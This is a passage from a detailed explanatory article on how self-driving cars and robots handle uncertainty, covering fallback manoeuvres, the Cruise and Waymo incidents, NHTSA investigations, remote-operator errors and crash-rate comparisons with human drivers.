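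The software also has to estimate the risk of each fallback. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings isn't performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. It might stop somewhere safe, but only by chance.

The rules for leaving a minimal risk condition are stricter than its definition. According to Kröger and Brettin, a 2024 ISO standard always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes its trip. EU rules let the vehicle move once its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the original cause is gone. But it is unclear whether either rule would have kept the Cruise car stopped, because its software treated the first stop as a step toward a minimal risk condition.

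Koopman proposes a rule that would have applied. After any detected collision, the car should wait briefly for remote staff, and nobody should move it until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone who may be underneath.

Whether the car should wait depends on the road and on *p*, the probability that somebody is under or against the car. The car should wait if *p* is above a threshold, found by weighing the expected harms as in the earlier braking example.

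Suppose moving with a person underneath is as bad as a serious crash, and waiting one minute on a 25 mph street has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a crash. Moving then makes sense only if *p*, the probability that someone is underneath, is below 1 in 10,000. Cruise's software had just braked for an object it treated as a possible person, so *p* was far higher. If waiting on a dark freeway had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a serious crash, moving would make sense at any *p* below 1 in 50.

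Koopman suspects that Cruise designed the quick pullover partly because its stranded cars had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. If so, pressure to keep stopped cars from blocking traffic contributed to a worse harm from caution.

### The fix and how often the failure might recur

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. From past driving and simulations, the company estimated that the old software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

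Fleets cover enough distance for even rare collisions to recur. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At that mileage, a fleet with Cruise's fault would have one such collision every 5 to 50 weeks. The tenfold range reflects how hard it is to estimate the frequency of an event that has happened once.

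### What each fallback needs to know

Stopping, pulling over, slowing down, looking again and asking a person all count as cautious, but they require different information and fail in different circumstances.

| Fallback | What the vehicle's software needs to know | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | What is close behind, and whether the spot is safe to stand in | In fast traffic, on a railway crossing, or in the way of an ambulance |
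| Pull over | Where the road edge is, what lies between, and whether anybody is touching the vehicle | After a collision, or when the sensors or map are at fault |
| Slow down | Whether the hazard is passable at any speed | When the vehicle must not enter the space ahead at all |
| Look again | How much time is left before it must brake | When time runs out or the next reading repeats the same error |
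| Ask a person | What to do while waiting, and how far to trust the answer | When the connection fails or the answer is late or wrong |

Stopping in place is a good default for slow robots because it requires the least information about what is ahead. When a car stops, the main danger is from vehicles behind it. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier work in which some of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle following. Under their assumptions, they judged this fallback unsafe.

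How hard the vehicle brakes also affects whether stopping is safe. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 0.8 g. If the car in front also brakes at 0.8 g, the driver behind needs a gap of about 20 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car in front brakes at 0.3 g, a gap of about 5 metres is enough. But the gentler stop takes 31 metres instead of 11, so it is possible only if the software detects the problem early.

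Pulling over gets the vehicle out of traffic but requires the most knowledge of its immediate surroundings. A Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026 stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to NTSB investigators, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student, who reported minor injuries, had already walked to the side of the road. This pullover was much safer than Cruise's because people knew where the injured person was before the car moved.

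Slowing down is a good response when extra time or a lighter impact would solve the problem. It doesn't help with a flooded road that the car can't cross. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, the company's cars might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane.

Looking again, ideally from a new position, is useful only while the vehicle still has room to stop or another way out.

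Asking a person for help may not avoid the problem of doubtful perception, because the person often sees the scene through the same cameras. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might stop, including flash ice, a broken power supply and interference by a passenger. A remote operator has to find out which reason applies, check that the cause has gone and plan a way back into traffic. The job may involve long quiet periods followed by sudden demands, sometimes from several vehicles at once. Kröger and Brettin think errors are likely, at least until operators have more experience.

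Countries also differ in how they divide the decision between vehicles and people. According to Kröger and Brettin, German rules require the remote operator to check manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. In Switzerland, if the vehicle can't leave its stopped position by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it.

The connection to a remote operator can fail too. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and asks an operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't control the car, and its own software wasn't built to drive there. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can still bring it to an adequate stop without the operator.

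### Robots that ask for help

Robotics researchers have studied when a robot should ask for help, mostly with household tasks. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential early method. A language model lists several possible actions for an instruction and scores each one. Conformal prediction then uses past instructions with known answers to decide which options to keep. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and asks for help otherwise.

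Suppose somebody tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot scores each option and keeps those that score at least 0.2, because in past cases the right option scored that high often enough to meet the designers' target. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If they score 0.90 and 0.06, it keeps only the plastic bowl and uses it without asking.

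The method can meet its target and still ask far too often, because a poor score leaves many options in the set. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reduces the number of questions by listing what the person might have meant, such as the left or the right hole for a block, and then judging which movements suit each meaning. This also makes the software less overconfident when none of the movements it can produce would work.

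In a task with many steps, a small mistake early on can ruin everything that follows. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a network to use changes in a robot model's uncertainty over time to decide when to ask for help. It found conformal prediction more useful as a baseline than as a solution. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still controls risk statistically, but sets the threshold for asking by running whole tasks and counting how many fail.

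*ENCP* (2026) shows that success can rise with the amount of help. An existing navigation model followed written directions through simulated buildings, and the software requested the right move whenever its set of possible moves was too large.

| When it asks | Ask rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 possible moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 | 32.3% | 91.1% |
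| More than 1 | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Each extra percentage point of asking raised success by about 0.9 points up to the 6.4% ask rate, but by only about 0.2 points between the last two settings. A robot that asks about more than two-thirds of its decisions is also close to being remote-controlled.

No people took part in this test. The simulator supplied the correct move every time, so the results are an upper limit on what human help could achieve at those ask rates. If a task involved four questions and a person answered each correctly 95% of the time, all four answers would be right in only 81% of attempts. (A navigating robot can recover from some wrong turns, so its success rate might fall less than that.)

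The robot's question in the microwave example is easier to answer than most questions from a car, because the person who asked for the bowl knows which one they meant. The robot can also hold a bowl until it gets an answer. A car's remote agent has to judge from video what is happening on a distant street while traffic waits.

### Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on

American drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

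Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced the problem to a feature meant to keep the company's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

The software recognized the bus and stopped for it, or began to, but then put a rule about not blocking traffic ahead of a rule about protecting children. As in the Cruise crash, stopping was the right action and the danger came from moving again.

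The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the problem and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it installed new software that no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

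The Austin school district disagreed and, in a letter that NHTSA published, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars without the new software.

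### What happened when a car asked

That explanation can't account for an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

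Up to that point, the car had done what advocates of caution recommend. It had stopped, detected that it was uncertain and asked a person. Waiting until the bus drove away would have delayed the car a little, but asking gave a person the chance to cancel a safe stop by mistake.

A single answer shouldn't always be enough to release a stopped car. Suppose its software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and remote agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

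$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx 16\%$$

That probability is far too high for driving past a bus where children are boarding. If a second agent, answering independently, also said "No", it would fall to about 0.4%. If the software had started at 50%, one "No" would reduce the probability to 2%. These figures are illustrative, since Waymo has not published how confident its software was. But they suggest that the car should accept one person's instruction to stay stopped and require stronger evidence before it moves.

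Talk1370 reports that the NTSB later added to its inquiry a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, writes that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote staff.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software, according to a Reuters report published by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had considerably improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

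NHTSA's query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and the published documents don't show how many of the later ones involved a wrong answer from remote staff. The new software may have corrected the original fault without preventing wrong answers from leading to the same violation. If so, Waymo would need to change how its cars use those answers, and better recognition of school buses would help mainly by reducing the number of questions to remote staff.

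Waymo has since had a similar failure. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, both because they had entered closed freeway lanes and because they had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand.

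## What road records show about cautious and assertive driving

The Cruise crash and Waymo's school-bus violations show how particular decisions went wrong, but not whether automated cars are generally too cautious or too assertive. US regulators have broader records because companies must report crashes that involve automated driving and owners can file complaints. These records include many examples of both faults, but they are a much better source for counting the harm cars did than the harm they prevented by slowing down.

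### Avride's lane changes

Avride runs about 200 self-driving cars, some of which carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA began investigating the cars on 6 May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), videos show the cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency wrote that this may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". An operator was in the driver's seat during every crash. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

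Assertiveness and incompetence are different faults. An assertive planner detects a car in the next lane and moves over anyway, but the same move could also happen because poor perception missed the car.

Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". It doesn't specify whether the software was confident about the other vehicle's position, its likely movement or the manoeuvre itself. In any of these cases, making the car more cautious only when its confidence was low would have helped little. Avride restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes whenever the software identified a potential conflict. This resembles the hard constraints that supporters of safety margins favour, but it still requires the car to detect the conflict.

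It is hard to tell how well this worked. Avride released the updates between January and March, before the investigation opened, and finished installing them on 27 April. The incidents that prompted the investigation were reported between December and April, so some cars may already have had part of the fix. The recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, but NHTSA is also investigating collisions with things straight ahead.

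### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but a driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA has been investigating its crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust since October 2024. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. The case covers about 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

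In 2021, when Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the nine crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In other crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

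A car can't become more cautious when its view is poor if its software hasn't detected the problem. But NHTSA selected these crashes because something went wrong, so they don't show how often the software detects a poor view and warns the driver in time. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). It also asked how long the software takes to recognise a poor view and then to alert the driver. The answers would help show whether a driver who responded to the alert could still stop in time.

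### Braking for nothing

NHTSA has also investigated cars that brake when nothing is in the way. The table shows the number of reports from owners and manufacturers after the agency removed duplicates.

| Vehicles | System that braked | Vehicles covered | Reports | Crashes | Reports of injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control and driver assistance | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
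| Honda CR-V and Accord | Emergency braking | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Emergency braking | About 295,000 | 475 | 3 | 3 |

The Teslas had about 37 reports per 1,000 vehicles and no known collisions. The CR-Vs and Accords had about one report per 1,000 vehicles, but 47 alleged crashes. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of danger.

How much speed the car loses probably explains part of the difference. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the Teslas typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but starts *τ* seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by

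$$\Delta v\times\tau$$

where Δ*v* is the speed lost. For a loss of 15 mph and a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is about 10 metres. At 65 mph, even a driver following one second behind has 29 metres. If the car in front braked to a standstill, the driver behind would need about 44 metres.

Emergency braking is meant to be harder and more abrupt. In the Honda totals for the CR-V and Accord, reported by Carrier Management (2024), owners of at least 46 vehicles alleged an injury but no crash, so hard braking may have hurt some people inside the car without a collision. According to NHTSA, Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system. But in July 2026, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) offered new software for some of these models because "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. The smaller Honda case, described in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic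 Emergency Braking*, involved eight injured people in three incidents.

NHTSA closed the Tesla case in June 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard", but said that closing it did not establish that there was no defect. In early 2022, Tesla had released updates aimed at the problem, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, so the decline is not a precise measure of the improvement.

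Tesla's move away from radar in 2021 appears in both investigations of its cars. NHTSA noticed that some of the needless-braking data fit the timing of the change, and the visibility investigation concerns the limits of cameras alone. Neither investigation proves that removing radar caused the problems, but a weaker set of sensors can produce both more false alarms and more missed detections.

None of these files records the collisions that the same braking systems prevented, so they can't give the ratio that mattered in the earlier false-alarm calculation, which is the number of crashes caused for each one avoided.

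### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights across the city. The cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars.

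In its account, Waymo emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it didn't say how many had stalled. The company still hadn't disclosed that number in early January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is roughly one long stop for every four or five signals crossed, although some of the stops may have happened away from those signals. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could have stopped several times.

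The stopped cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout, according to SFCTA. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

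A confirmation rule that works for a single car can fail for a fleet, because a blackout makes every car uncertain at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 20 minutes of driving, or 50 requests a minute in total, and remote staff can answer 40. The queue grows until about 200 cars are standing still, since the other 800 then send only 40 requests a minute. Each car waits about five minutes. If the cars asked half as often, there would be hardly any queue. (Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, so these figures are only an illustration.)

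Koopman, the safety researcher who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The backlog supports this, but the cars' design also mattered, because they waited where they blocked traffic. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for where and how a vehicle may stop.

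Waymo says it can now alert the whole fleet to a power outage, so cars at dark traffic lights don't need to send queries. This better information reduces queries without requiring the cars to accept more risk when they are uncertain. Other causes of gridlock remain. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that San Francisco had to tow Waymo cars again on 4 July, and that NHTSA's administrator gave developers until the end of that month to stop obstructing emergency crews.

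### Waymo's crash rates

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%).

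Waymo has since published larger counts on its website. This table gives the December 2025 figures for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. The intervals are a rough calculation from the counts, and they are somewhat too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
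| Vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | 41% | 17% to 59% |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Sideways contact | 23 | 3 | 87% | 62% to 97% |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | 31% | 68% fewer to 31% more |

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Serious-injury crashes are much rarer, which makes the estimate for them less precise. Waymo's figures up to March, which cover about 220 million miles, imply around three instead of 50. That is a 94% reduction, with an interval of roughly 82% to 99%.

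The choice of human benchmark now creates more uncertainty than the number of crashes. In a July 2026 comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, close to Waymo's own figure (Streetsblog USA, 2026). The reduction for crashes of all kinds was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, possibly because police there record crashes differently.

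According to Walford, a contrary analysis from Hunter College found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and over three times as high in the San Francisco Bay Area. Professional drivers are a reasonable standard for a taxi company, but this analysis compares cars in one set of cities with drivers in another, where speeds and streets differ. Waymo's benchmark uses the places where its cars operate, so the Hunter College result is weaker evidence about whether Waymo's cars drive more safely than the people around them.

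### What being hit from behind can show

A car that brakes needlessly should be hit from behind more often, and Uber's record before the Tempe crash seems to fit. In its 37 incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles rear-ended the test car 25 times and sideswiped it eight times. The NTSB records list only two incidents in which Uber's car hit something. In one, it struck a bent bollard, and in the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

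Uber's cars may have been rear-ended while waiting at red lights or slowing for real hazards. The published summary doesn't separate these cases from unnecessary braking, so the high share of rear-end collisions doesn't show that the cars braked unnecessarily. Also, if a car rarely hits anything, most of its crashes will be ones in which someone else hits it.

A crash type's share of all crashes can be misleading, because it can rise even when crashes of that type become less frequent. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 13% of the airbag crashes expected with human drivers and 43% of Waymo's, but Waymo had 41% fewer of them than expected with human drivers. Their share was higher because other types fell even more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report driverless crashes, and points out that such a comparison needs no mileage data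 but doesn't measure crash rates.

The same paper uses quasi-induced exposure, a method that estimates how much a group of vehicles drives from how often other drivers hit them. This normally works because the vehicles that are hit are close to a random sample of traffic. But if automated cars are rear-ended more often because they brake needlessly, the method will overestimate how much they drive and understate the effect.

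A fair test would compare how often other vehicles rear-end automated and human-driven cars per mile, on the same roads and at the same times of day. Both groups would need the same reporting threshold. In 41% of the crashes on Waymo's dashboard, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and few human drivers would report such a small impact. Investigators would then have to use the sensor recordings to determine whether each struck car was standing still, had braked for a real hazard, or had braked for nothing.

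The available figures allow a very rough version of the first step. Human-driven cars would have been hit from behind in about 28 of the 57 expected front-to-rear crashes, since each ordinary rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that is hit. Streetsblog USA reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often. If that also holds for crashes with airbags, Waymo's cars hit another car from behind in about three of their 34 crashes and were hit in the other 31. By this estimate, other drivers hit Waymo cars from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars. The true rate could easily be 25% lower or 50% higher, and the estimate combines two studies that count different crashes. It gives no sign of widespread needless braking, but it also doesn't show that Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often than human-driven cars.

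### Separating caution from everything else

Waymo's low crash rates are good evidence that a car can be cautious enough to stop and ask for help without becoming dangerous overall. But they don't show how much of the 82% reduction comes from responding to uncertainty, because Waymo's cars also never drive drunk or look at a phone, have sensors facing in every direction, and operate only where the company chooses. The same software could be too cautious at dark traffic lights and not cautious enough around school buses, and neither problem would be visible in the average.

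Crash rates also omit some of the harm caused by caution. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse, injury-crash figures don't include that harm because there was no collision.

A company could isolate the effect of caution by running identical cars on the same roads and changing only how much they slow down when unsure. But injury crashes are now so rare that this test would take years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between two halves of a fleet, the company would need about 350 injury crashes in the half that has more. At Waymo's recent rate of one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, each half would have to drive about 500 million miles. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so the test would take about five years, and its engineers could not change the rest of the software during that time.

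Near misses and hard braking happen far more often than injuries, so a company could compare their rates within weeks. It would first need to show that fewer of them means fewer injuries, since the Tesla and Honda files show that unnecessary braking can have very different consequences.
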